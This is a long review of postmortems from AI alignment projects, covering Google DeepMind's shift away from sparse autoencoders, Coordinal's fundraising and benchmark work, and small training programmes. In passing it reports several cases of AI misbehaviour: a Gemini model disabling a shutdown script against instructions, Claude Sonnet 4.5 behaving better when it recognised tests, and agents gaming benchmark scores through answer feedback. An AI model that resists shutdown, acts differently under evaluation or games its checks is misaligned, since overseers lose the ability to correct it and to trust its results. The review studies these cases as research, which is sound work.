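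Marks had never thought SAEs had to be complete to be useful. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and partial understanding should already be useful. For example, he and his colleagues had used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without data that isolated gender from the other cues. He acknowledged that somebody had since done well on the same task simply by deleting gendered words, which made him less confident that their approach would work on harder cases.

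### The pragmatic turn

By July 2025, Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, as he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had once given interpretability a low chance of enormous success, and now gave it a high chance of moderate success. He also called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

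In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It advised researchers to begin with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or using a probe, and build something complicated only if those fail. Researchers following their curiosity should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm what they think they have found.

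The post criticises how the team chose what to measure, whereas the March report mostly discussed what was wrong with SAEs. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and could have progressed much faster by measuring SAEs on proxy tasks. In the six months after Anthropic's main 2023 paper on SAEs, it had learned little about whether they could make activations understandable in general. The team had reduced the SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how much that mattered.

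An experiment at Anthropic reinforced the lesson. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate dropped unexpectedly to 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers recorded the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted this pattern from the model's activations. This made the model less aware that it was being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team would have predicted that SAEs would help with a task like this, but SAEs did no better than the pattern from a single pair of prompts. The team noted that the pattern might itself contain something that encourages bad behaviour, though it did not think so in this case.

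The team learned a similar lesson from one of its own projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after the user asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its task or obey. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. They stopped investigating at that point, without using any tools that look inside the model. Another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

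The team still saw a role for SAEs in discovery, when researchers do not know what they are looking for. A project it supervised had used them to find that a model internally represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. Altering these latents could make the model invent answers or decline easy questions. In a footnote, the team cited a study in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at spotting personal information, although they did worse when the text was only in English.

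### Criticism of the new approach

The most prominent critic in the comments was Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He doubted that people make important scientific discoveries by asking which project will have the greatest impact within ten years. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before working them out. He feared that choosing projects this way steers researchers away from deep questions, and that work of this kind might drift from making models safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

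Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March report, replied that most progress comes from incremental work and that many such projects could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. He wanted Ngo to say openly that his criticism depended on rejecting this view. Ngo softened some of his wording and said he considered other areas of safety research much worse examples of the problem. But he still believed that only principled scientific work is reliably beneficial, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

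The team had already accepted part of Ngo's case in its post. It agreed that undirected research might produce the most important insights, said its members disagreed about how much of it to do, and wanted some of the field to continue with it. It argued only that the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity already attracts plenty of people to basic science.

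A critic raised a different objection in 2026, arguing that the pragmatic approach requires researchers who look inside a model to beat methods that skip this extra work. Projects would survive if they improved a score, whether or not they explained anything, so the approach might both lose to simpler methods and fail to produce understanding. For example, a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words might help with monitoring while describing thoughts that the activations do not contain.

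The team's post offers a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. A researcher can also predict the effect of a specific change to a model and then check. These tasks reward a correct explanation as well as a better score. But the team had doubts about the hidden-goal exercise, because the investigators had access to the training documents and could get far by searching them well. The critic's concern seems most serious for subjects on which nobody can yet design a good test. For those, the team usually advised waiting for better models.

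### Gemma Scope 2

The team continued to release SAEs. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after its post on pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of tools for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. It hoped researchers would use the collection to study false statements, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

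Google DeepMind's own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, was more restrained. It reminded readers that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and said the team hoped the tools would still be useful to others. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for every layer of ten models, as well as transcoders, which are related networks that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

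The release is consistent with the March decision, which kept SAEs as a tool, but a reader of the March report might not have expected a project of this size nine months later. The word "deprioritise" is vague about resources, and neither announcement gives the number of staff who worked on the project, so outsiders cannot judge how much effort the team moved away from SAEs.

The team applied some of what it learned from the March experiments to the new SAEs. Every SAE it trained on a base Gemma 3 model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, as the March report had recommended. The team also used the design it had praised for reducing absorption.

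The sparsity penalty also changed. A penalty that only counts active latents is the same for ten latents that are each active on 1% of tokens as for one that is active on 10%. Some SAEs therefore develop latents that are active very often, many of which are hard to interpret. In March the researchers had tried adding a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. This term is ten times as large for the single frequent latent (0.1² = 0.01) as for the ten rare ones together (10 × 0.01² = 0.001), so it discourages frequent latents. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have an extra frequency penalty for the same purpose.

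Smith and colleagues had warned that this penalty might only hide the problem by splitting one hard-to-interpret latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They also suspected that some frequent latents might represent something real that nobody yet knew how to interpret. They had not tested the change on steering or probing, and they said they published it for others to try, not as an established improvement.

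## Coordinal and a five-week alignment programme

Two very small organisations published postmortems in 2026. Coordinal had tried to automate alignment research, and the other organisation had run a five-week programme for people who wanted to work on the hardest part of alignment. Unlike Google DeepMind's, their postmortems were mostly about money, workload and administration.

### Coordinal's plan

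Ronak Mehta, who has a doctorate in machine learning, finished MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in autumn 2024. He left his engineering job and joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations. There he concluded that hardly anyone was working on automating safety research.

In its pitch on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Coordinal Research argued that companies were already using AI agents to make AI more capable and that safety researchers were adopting them too slowly. It offered a tool to help researchers turn an idea into a detailed specification and some starting code, and a "scaffold", software that lets a language model carry out a long task by itself. Given a research plan, the scaffold would read the background literature, write code, evaluate experimental results and write a report. A job of reasonable size cost about $100, not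 counting specialised processors.

Coordinal gave itself three months to release the first tool to safety researchers and start using the scaffold to answer other people's open questions. It said the project could fail if current models were not good enough, computing cost too much, researchers did not trust the tools, or the tools helped people build dangerous AI.

### Eighteen months of fundraising

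| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mehta parts with a partner from the incubator and teams up with Jacques Thibodeau |
| First half of 2025 | They pitch to four grant-makers without success |
| April 2025 | A funder who had turned both of them down reconsiders, after an email that took Mehta three hours to write |
| October 2025 | Mehta and Thibodeau split |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Mehta works with a new co-founder, and they split too |
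| February 2026 | Mehta shows the app to a friend and decides to stop unless someone funds the work |
| April 2026 | The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, turns down a $1 million budget |

Donors on Manifund gave Coordinal $125,062, including a single donation of $85,000. By then the founders had lost patience with grant-makers, who took months to decide, and had set up a company in the hope of raising money faster. Mehta told the donors that Coordinal had signed a SAFE for the full amount, a contract that gives an investor a right to shares later. If someone bought the company, Manifund would pass the proceeds to the donors in proportion to their gifts.

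The company had trouble raising more money. Mehta found that investors in AI safety mostly wanted security products, so he went back to asking for grants. More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for at most six months. He had also been spending about $5,000 a month of his own money while he waited for decisions. He came to think that a small grant can do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without providing enough to finish.

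Coefficient Giving had asked for a budget for an organisation that would automate research replication. Mehta proposed three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing for a year. The foundation said he did not have enough research experience. Mehta also regretted refusing to estimate how much Coordinal would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He had thought such numbers meaningless, and still seems to, but now suspects funders wanted them.

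### The benchmark and the app

In early 2026, Mehta made a last push to finish an app that anyone could use and to get a leading score on RE-Bench, a benchmark that Wijk, Lin and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. RE-Bench measures how well AI agents do AI research and development compared with human experts. It has seven tasks, and Mehta put the scores on a common scale so that he could average them.

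He ran the full set about 17 times and single tasks about 77 times. With outliers removed, the average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. Six of the seven tasks gave genuine results on every run, and three scored well above the benchmark's reference solution. He used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released the previous May, so the gain came from the software around the model.

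Part of Mehta's work was stopping the agent from cheating. An agent that can see how each of its guesses scores can find a hidden answer without solving the task. For example, if the answer is a number from 1 to 1,000 and the agent learns whether each guess is too high or too low, it needs at most ten guesses. Mehta removed this feedback from the score logs. He also fixed faults in the scoring scripts and added a way for the system to recover when a task involved more text than the model could handle.

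The result is impressive for one person, but it is hard to say how much the agent improved at research. Some of the fixes repaired the test setup, so the starting score of 0.547 probably understated the agent's ability. Mehta also improved the system on the same seven tasks he used to measure it, as Ought had done when it chose its settings after seeing the data. He sent the results to METR but got no clear follow-up, and he did not pursue it because newer models were already matching or beating his results.

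RE-Bench also covers AI research in general, whereas Coordinal had promised to automate safety research. Mehta's postmortem mentions no open question in alignment that the system answered. In 2025 the founders hoped to use the system for an application to a MATS research group, but they could not adapt it to the kind of research the application required.

The app did worse. A user could log in, paste a document into a box and start a research project on a rented machine. In mid-February Mehta gave it to a friend, who could not work out how to use it. It had too many settings, it was unclear how large a project should be, and Mehta had no tutorial ready. He had rarely shown the work to anyone because it never met his standards. He later thought he should have ignored the platform and run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier, when the results would have helped him raise money.

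That regret is in some tension with his complaint about small grants. The $30,000 he spent on his best result was less than a quarter of what donors had given him, so he already had the money for those experiments in mid-2025. A larger grant would have paid salaries and spared him a lot of fundraising, but it might also have paid for more work on an app that nobody had tried.

### Whether outsiders can build safety tools

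Mehta's most general lesson is that outsiders find it hard to do "counterfactual" safety work, meaning work that would not have happened without them. He mainly has platforms and tools in mind, and he thinks the leading laboratories and the makers of agent software build most of these anyway, and faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made one of his early scaffolds redundant and later gained roughly the same features as his program for managing several coding sessions at once. Tools like his for overseeing agents also appeared in other products.

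The laboratories are also automating alignment research. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents had found a way to make a model less deceptive while preserving its abilities. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

An earlier startup had run into similar trouble. Its founders planned to use the language model GPT-3 to automate companies' business processes in exchange for data useful to alignment research. In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, Elverlin blamed its failure on the rapid progress of language models and the ordinary difficulties of startups.

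Coordinal's pitch had mentioned the many companies building agents only as a reason to hurry. The four risks it listed did not include one of those companies releasing much the same tool. A founder who had foreseen this might have chosen work that a better model would not replace.

It is still hard to tell how much the competition mattered. Coordinal went through two co-founder splits, changed its legal form and never released a finished product to researchers. A company with those problems could have failed even if Claude Code had not existed. Elverlin's account leaves the same uncertainty, because he too named both causes and their effects cannot be separated using a single failure.

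Coordinal wanted safety researchers to have good automation, and without its product they can still use Claude Code. The company feared that capabilities researchers would get more out of such tools. Closing that gap might require training and adapted workflows more than another platform. Mehta and Thibodeau ran Claude Code workshops for MATS, which Mehta thought were generally not very successful.

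The lesson applies least to work whose value depends on independence, such as Apollo Research's comparison of probes, because a laboratory cannot independently check itself. Mehta's advice is therefore most useful to people who plan to build general research tools, who should ask how much of their work will still be useful when the next model comes out.

The company is now dormant, and the SAFE remains in force. Mehta applied for a job at METR but did not get through the trial period. He has been doing contract work on automation tools and was leaning towards automated philosophy or advocacy. He valued the skills he had gained, which included running cloud systems and ending a partnership without a quarrel.

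### The Moonshot Alignment Program

AI-Plans, a small group that runs alignment hackathons, announced its programme in *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*. The programme was to run from 2 August to 6 September 2025. Participants would work in teams of three to five, each person spending at least ten hours a week on methods that might control even a superintelligence. Teams could choose among four tracks, including agent foundations and neuroscience, or propose their own idea. Applicants sent in a CV, took a test of 15 timed questions and then formed teams that submitted proposals. AI-Plans guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and the first 100 teams.

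The programme got 298 applicants. About half had doctorates, and some were senior staff at companies such as Nvidia and Meta. About 15 people took part. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser blamed a disorganised start that came two weeks late, and traced the delay to two tasks that took far longer than expected.

The larger one was the feedback, which the organiser had planned to delegate to more technical teammates. But a reviewer also needed to write well, understand what alignment research requires and have several free hours a day, and only the organiser met all these requirements. At ten minutes each, 298 replies would take about 50 hours. Applications closed on 27 July, six days before the planned start, so leaving the replies until then would have meant more than eight hours of work a day.

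A teammate had meanwhile written reviewing software based on a Bradley–Terry model, which ranks applicants from pairwise comparisons. The model gives each applicant a strength, and the chance that a reviewer prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The organiser suspected that the software was too complicated but did not want to discourage a volunteer. Fixing it took several days, and reviewing by hand turned out to be faster.

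The other task was writing a research guide for each track. Even a high-level guide required a lot of reading and mathematics, including for the team's technical members.

The organiser plans to announce the next programme at least three months ahead, start with a reading list, ask experienced researchers for help earlier and avoid trying out new software at the last minute. Only the first 50 applicants will be guaranteed personal feedback. In a comment under the announcement, the organiser described a slightly different plan, with another 50 places for people willing to pay $10. The organiser also said there that the team was building its own event software because it was frustrated with an existing service, which may bring back the software problem the postmortem identified.

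These fixes should help the next programme start on time, but it is less clear that they will keep people in it. Sending a CV takes little effort, and the announcement had warned that places were limited, so the fall from 298 to 15 does not mean that 283 people gave up because of the delay. The organiser did not say how many had qualified, how many had formed teams or how many had left after 2 August. The postmortem also did not describe what the 15 participants worked on or whether any of their ideas held up. It explains why the programme went badly as an event, but not whether five weeks is long enough to make a serious attempt at the problem.

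One reader replied that the organiser should have started on time and either dropped the feedback to rejected applicants or sent it a month after the programme, since it was not critical to what the programme offered. This is simpler than any of the organiser's own fixes. The reader also praised the organiser for failing in public, which attracts people who can help, warns others about mistakes and makes them less afraid of embarrassment. The organiser had recruited two people through the preparations. The group's first hackathon had been just as chaotic and its second had gone well, which gave some reason for optimism about a second attempt at the programme.

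### AFFINE's seminar

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in a Czech chateau in spring 2026, had similar aims and much more money. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives a budget of $179,520, which a private funder covered. The organisers did not expect new research within the month, but wrote that they would be disappointed if the seminar failed to produce people with a deep understanding of alignment. Johannes Mayer, who later served as a mentor, warned in the comments that newcomers tend to escape from the hard problem into reading and mathematics, where it is clear what to do next.

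*AFFINE a retrospective* describes a related difficulty. The seminar's thirty participants did not at first believe that nobody would judge them on output. According to one participant, the organisers called a mandatory session halfway through to tell everyone to stop chasing presentable results. The organisers admitted that they had "messed up a bunch" and planned a clearer mission statement, fewer scheduled activities and a mentor for each participant. But the figures they gave were all participants' own ratings, such as 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers conceded that they could not measure their main aim, which was to free people to think without worrying about output. They also had a reason to stress the good news, because at about the same time AFFINE was asking donors for two months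 of minimum wage for its core team to prepare a second seminar in January. It cited the participants' enthusiasm as evidence that the team could do the job.

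## What the reports record and what they leave out

The reports on the seven projects describe what the researchers tried and why they thought the results were disappointing. They contain much less about what the work cost, who disagreed, and what result would have made the researchers stop.

In the table, "Recorded" means that the report is specific enough for another team to use the information. "Partly" means that the report is vague, that only one of two paired reports covers the point, or that the information appeared in a comment, an interview or a later document. Anything a team published before the outcome counts too. The marks are judgments, and a reader could reasonably move some of them by a step.

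| | Debate and Ought | MIRI | ARC | Redwood | Google DeepMind, facts | Google DeepMind, SAEs | Coordinal and the five-week programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Recorded | Partly | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Result with numbers | Partly | Absent | Partly | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Partly |
| Cause | Recorded | Partly | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
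| Alternatives considered | Recorded | Partly | Partly | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Cost | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Recorded |
| Internal disagreement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Advice to others | Partly | Absent | Partly | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

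Three of the reports include figures that were easy to collect but are less informative than they look. ARC counted entries but not hires, Coordinal had scores on a general benchmark but none on safety research, and the organiser of the five-week programme counted applicants but did not describe their work.

A failure is stronger evidence against a method when more work went into it. Another team might sensibly retry a method that disappointed two people after a month, but the case for retrying is much weaker if it disappointed fifteen people for a year. Google DeepMind's team reported that its study of factual recall took six to seven months of full-time work, which is the sort of figure a later team needs, but it gave no comparable figure for sparse autoencoders.

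Mehta, who ran one of the smallest organisations, gave the fullest account of money. He gave figures for his funding, computing bills and personal spending, and estimated that the three jobs he was doing at once (running an organisation, research engineering and cloud engineering) would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates. He was working alone by then, which may have made it easier to be frank.

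No team named in advance the result that would make it quit. The debate researchers came closest, with a 90% target and a description of what kind of failure would be useful, and ARC's contest at least had a deadline. Without a stopping rule, a team can quit because it has run out of money or enthusiasm and later describe the evidence as decisive, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true. Mehta did make funding a condition of continuing, but by then he was burned out. Nanda's team seems to have learned the most about when to stop, since it later advised researchers to give a curiosity-driven project about two weeks before looking for a test of what they had found.

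### Causes the authors could not separate

Some of the gaps exist because the researchers did not know the answers. Soares offered three possible causes for MIRI's failure and could not choose among them. Redwood listed three remedies without knowing which would have helped. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that their sparse probes had several problems at once.

A team can separate the suspected causes of a failure only by rerunning the project with one thing changed. If there are three suspected causes, testing each remedy alone takes three more runs, and testing every combination takes seven. Redwood Research planned a similar test for a successful classifier, removing its techniques one at a time. The same method works on a failure if the team adds one suspected remedy at a time, but after seeing the results, Redwood moved on to simpler tasks instead.

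Skipping the reruns is usually reasonable for the team but bad for everyone else. Researchers who have decided to leave a subject would have to do the extra work, mostly for the benefit of strangers who might take it up later. A funder could pay for a few reruns, but none of the seven accounts mentions such an offer.

A stated cause can be anything from a tested explanation to a guess, and readers have to check which. Google DeepMind's team tested its main suspicion by retraining its autoencoders. Barnes and Christiano could show the obfuscated argument itself. Ought blamed the small size of its arguments but never tried larger ones. The organiser of the five-week programme has not yet run a second one with the new rules.

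### What the authors held back

Other gaps were deliberate. Mehta wrote that he would not say much about his two splits with co-founders, told readers to assume the standard reasons, and showed the text to both people before he published it. He thought both splits were right and should have come sooner. Founders can learn from this that the choice of partner matters, but not what the early signs of a bad match were.

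An alignment author has reason to leave out colleagues' names, since the field is small and former colleagues may need each other's recommendations. Software engineers' rule that postmortems should be blameless also seems to support this, but its purpose was to get people to describe events in more detail. Alignment authors who want to spare their colleagues tend to leave out the events along with the names. The dialogue about Kwa's year at MIRI avoided this because the people he criticised, or their teammates, could reply in the same place.

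*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, by the organiser of the five-week programme, mentions stress and anxiety that eased after a move to a residence shared with more experienced researchers. The organiser had also replaced the weekly progress meetings with a single call to each teammate. The larger organisations' main reports include nothing as personal, although workload and morale presumably affected those projects too.

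Disagreement is the hardest thing to find in these reports, because people who sign a report together naturally print what they can all accept. In *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts on what he thinks went wrong in the alignment field over the last decade, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that group statements tend to become "accountability sinks" because no individual has to answer for them. He would rather have individuals publish their cruxes, the beliefs a decision depends on, and say so openly when one proves false or they change their minds. His example is Anthropic's early intention not to advance AI capabilities. Ngo thinks that if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed that intention publicly, employees and outsiders could have reacted properly when the company started advancing them.

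Some groups also keep research private to avoid speeding up AI. Ngo gives MIRI credit for doing so, since it gave up money and prestige. A member of another research group, ACS, described a similar decision in the comments. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were held back by having no space to write out their thoughts, and why they would be bad at acting independently. The members saw ways to make models more capable, wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising funds, and the commenter complained that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." Outsiders cannot easily tell such a group from one that had no ideas.

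### What came out elsewhere

Much of the missing information is available, but in places where a reader of the report would not look. Ought explained on the EA Forum in 2022 why its 2020 experiments had been hard to learn from. A month before Redwood published its postmortem, Ziegler said on a podcast that adversarial training had not improved reliability on ordinary stories. Nanda wrote in a comment that his team disagreed about how much the probing experiment should count.

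Critics raised the subject of Redwood's finances, saying that it had about $20 million in funding and a research team of 15 people at its peak, or 20 with interns. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied that the funding figure was misleading because around a third of it was for Constellation, a shared workspace that Redwood ran. That leaves roughly $13 million for everything else Redwood did. This is a very loose upper limit on the cost of the injury classifier, which was only one of several projects.

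In the same exchange, Thomas compared the classifier with earlier work in which people had also searched by hand for a model's mistakes. He had tried a model from Meta's Dynabench project that judged whether a text was positive or negative, and it had seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's. This is one person's impression of a different task, but it gives some context for the doubling of attack time that Redwood had measured. Although the result was a failure by Redwood's own standard, the classifier may still have been better than earlier ones.

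Publishing on a forum made these additions possible and sometimes made the report itself more accurate. After Habryka's question, Redwood put a correction at the top of its first post. Few other teams updated old reports this way. Ought's 2020 report still describes a next round of experiments that never took place.

Obscure projects get less of this help. Mehta's long postmortem initially drew no comments on the EA Forum, so nobody there asked why he had not spent the money on benchmark experiments sooner, or whether the system had ever answered an alignment question.

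### Projects that never got a report

Nobody knows how many projects ended without a published report, but people who were there remember some. Ngo knows of two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). He writes in a footnote that neither went very far, but gives no further details. He recalls that DeepMind had a large virtual game world called Gaia, in which artificial agents were to hunt and eat one another and so develop intelligence roughly as animals did. He doesn't think anything came of it. He also worked at DeepMind in 2019 with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic on training virtual characters to follow instructions, and says he was very unproductive because he felt alienated from the work.

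Gaia was an attempt to build intelligence, not to align it, and memory is unreliable. Still, a single researcher could name several such efforts at two employers, so the documented cases are probably a small share. They are also unusual, because the people who wrote them up had the time to write, an employer that allowed it and a forum they already knew. Frequencies taken from the seven cases, such as how often a team blames its own execution, may not hold for the projects that nobody wrote up.

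Most projects end gradually. People move to other work, the person who understood the code leaves, and the write-up gets harder each month. An organiser of the AI Alignment Prize promised to share lessons, but readers never found them.

Successful projects go unexamined for a different reason. Their teams have no disappointment to explain, even if the success later has effects they did not want. Ngo's most serious charges concern such projects.

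### Why researchers publish successes

Machine-learning researchers have similar habits, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a method does nothing, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. A team that tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. If the team reports only that version, every number in the paper may be accurate while the conclusion is false.

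The best-known demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues, from 2018. They trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers that start the process, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms. Researchers at the time often reported five runs or fewer, and some papers averaged only the best of them. A researcher who assumed that the bad runs were faulty could exaggerate a method's performance by leaving them out, without meaning to mislead.

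Researchers have tried to create places to publish the missing results. In 2019 the NeurIPS conference hosted a workshop called Retrospectives, which invited researchers to reassess their own published papers, including flaws they had left out and conclusions they no longer believed. It ran again at two conferences in 2020, and by the end of that year it also accepted surveys and meta-analyses, but the series seems to have stopped there. Another workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, began at NeurIPS in 2020 and collects appealing ideas that were expected to work but didn't, along with explanations of why. It returned to NeurIPS in each of the next three years and moved to the ICLR conference in 2025.

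It makes sense that the second workshop lasted longer, because submitting a failed idea gives a researcher a publication from work that would otherwise have produced nothing, while writing a retrospective weakens a paper already on their record. Neither workshop was meant for projects that failed because their founders fell out or their applications software didn't work.

A negative result can also reach a leading conference without special treatment. ICML accepted the study by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025, although most of its findings went against sparse autoencoders. The study used 113 datasets and examined a method that hundreds of people were using or considering, so its negative findings were newsworthy. An equally careful negative result about a tool unknown to others would have had a harder time getting accepted.

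Alignment researchers who publish on forums avoid some of these pressures, since no reviewer demands a better score and posts can be any length, but they face others. One commenter on LessWrong argued that because the field lacks rigour and agreed measures, it rewards people who announce new directions and invent terms for them. The commenter thought that many researchers would still avoid publishing just to advance their careers, because they believe the problem is the most important one and do not want to draw attention away from better work.

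Donors also read the forums. AFFINE published its participants' ratings at about the time it was asking for money, and Mehta came to suspect that funders had wanted a risk estimate he did not believe in. If he is right, funders were rewarding the applicant for expressing confidence he did not have, and applicants who want another grant may overstate their confidence in their final reports too.

### Mistakes that no single project can see

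A project report assesses whether the team achieved the project's aim. Two retrospectives from 2026 examine assumptions that many projects shared.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) is a series of three short posts by someone who helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. In these policies, AI companies say which dangerous abilities in a model would make them hold back until they had adequate safeguards. The posts describe a three-step plan from 2024. Companies would first gain time, mostly through such voluntary commitments. Researchers would then learn to get useful work out of AI systems that were strong but not yet too dangerous, and finally use that work to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

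The plan needed each step, but the teams worked on them separately. A group that tested models for dangerous abilities could do its job very well, and truthfully report success in a postmortem, yet achieve little if companies ignored the results. By 2026 the author thought commitments made by individual companies were unlikely to hold. Other companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, some with no mention of withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had since loosened its own.

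The final step, turning AI assistance into solutions, is an even clearer example of the problem. According to the author, people put the least effort into working out how to do it, and many hoped to improvise. No team had taken on that task, so none could report a failure.

The posts are less reliable on particular projects. The author wrote them very quickly for a writing residency and judged several large research agendas at once. In the second post, one short paragraph covers ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, two other programmes and ambitious interpretability, and concludes that none has "really paid off in a massive way". The paragraph gives no reasons, and a programme that needs ten years would look the same after four. One reader said the plan described was that of the people around Constellation, not of the whole field. Another thought the author exaggerated in saying that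 the safety community no longer had an independent existence outside Anthropic. The author's answer to the title question was no, partly because practical work on aligning current models had gone better than expected.

In the opening post of his series, Ngo makes a more fundamental criticism, that the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do) but mostly did the opposite. His main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers who cared about alignment developed RLHF for language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of them also led the effort to make the models larger. Ngo traces ChatGPT to this work and considers its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

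Each group could say that someone else would have done the same thing anyway, but Ngo points out that this was most likely to be another group of alignment researchers with the same excuse. People also argued that using up the easy improvements early was safer because later progress would be slower and less sudden. Ngo replies that they applied this argument to one input after another, always assuming that some other input would limit the overall pace.

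Separate postmortems can miss the combined effect of several projects. For example, suppose AI progress moves at the pace of the slowest of three inputs, say algorithms, money and computing hardware, and all three are now equal. A team that doubles one input can correctly calculate that its work changes nothing if the other two stay the same. But if three teams each make this calculation and double a different input, progress doubles.

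Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF as an alignment technique, has written his own assessment of its effects. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this because Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, gave fairly unhinged answers. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective but finds it very defensive, and says almost none of the field's other leading figures have published one.

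One commenter offered a plainer explanation for the outcome, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and that talking about powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it is unclear whether a better strategy existed. Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, thought Ngo had been too kind to MIRI, which had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, since it began with theory and the team never reached the dangerous part.

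Ngo also had to reconstruct other people's motives from their writing and his memories, and he didn't show most of them the text first. He has withdrawn a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper. He also reports that Christiano denies the claim, made in a recent book on DeepMind, that he supported scaling up GPT-2. Members of a team would be less likely to make such errors about their own project. Ngo's preferred remedy is a return to fundamental theory, which is also the kind of research he is most excited about. Several readers noted that such research has produced little so far.

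### The case for short, early reports

Few people would write a postmortem complete enough to fill every row of the table. Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided early on to publish work that was less finished. Nanda (2024) introduced the first collection that April in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, describing it as short pieces that did not yet meet the team's standard for a paper, including replications and negative results. The team got the idea from monthly updates by Anthropic's researchers.

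Smith and colleagues gave the same reason for publishing their results on sparse autoencoders informally. They thought the material was not a good fit for a paper but might benefit others. If they had waited until it was suitable for one, researchers elsewhere might have spent many more months on the same designs.

Early reports also record what a team believed before it knew the outcome. In the April update, the team said its two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Eleven months later it deprioritised that basic research. Both documents are public, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' memory of how hopeful they were.

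Early results are often wrong, and usually too positive. Preliminary findings came out before the study of 113 datasets. A few months later, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that the results were "now substantially more negative". Redwood's first post was also too positive and was not corrected for four months. Both corrections were prominent, but anyone who read only the first version would have kept the wrong impression.

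Waiting does not guarantee a better account. Ought gave its most useful explanation only when readers happened to ask, and MIRI has still not published a longer version of its 2020 notice.

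## Whether the reports changed what other researchers did

A postmortem can change what its authors do next, change what other researchers do, or stop somebody from repeating a known mistake. Changes in the authors' own plans are easy to see, because the same people publish both the postmortem and the next project. Ought built a research assistant, for example, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team began testing its tools on practical tasks. Effects on other researchers are much harder to establish. An avoided mistake leaves almost no public record, since a team that reads about Redwood's borderline examples and pays its own contractors differently has no particular reason to say so.

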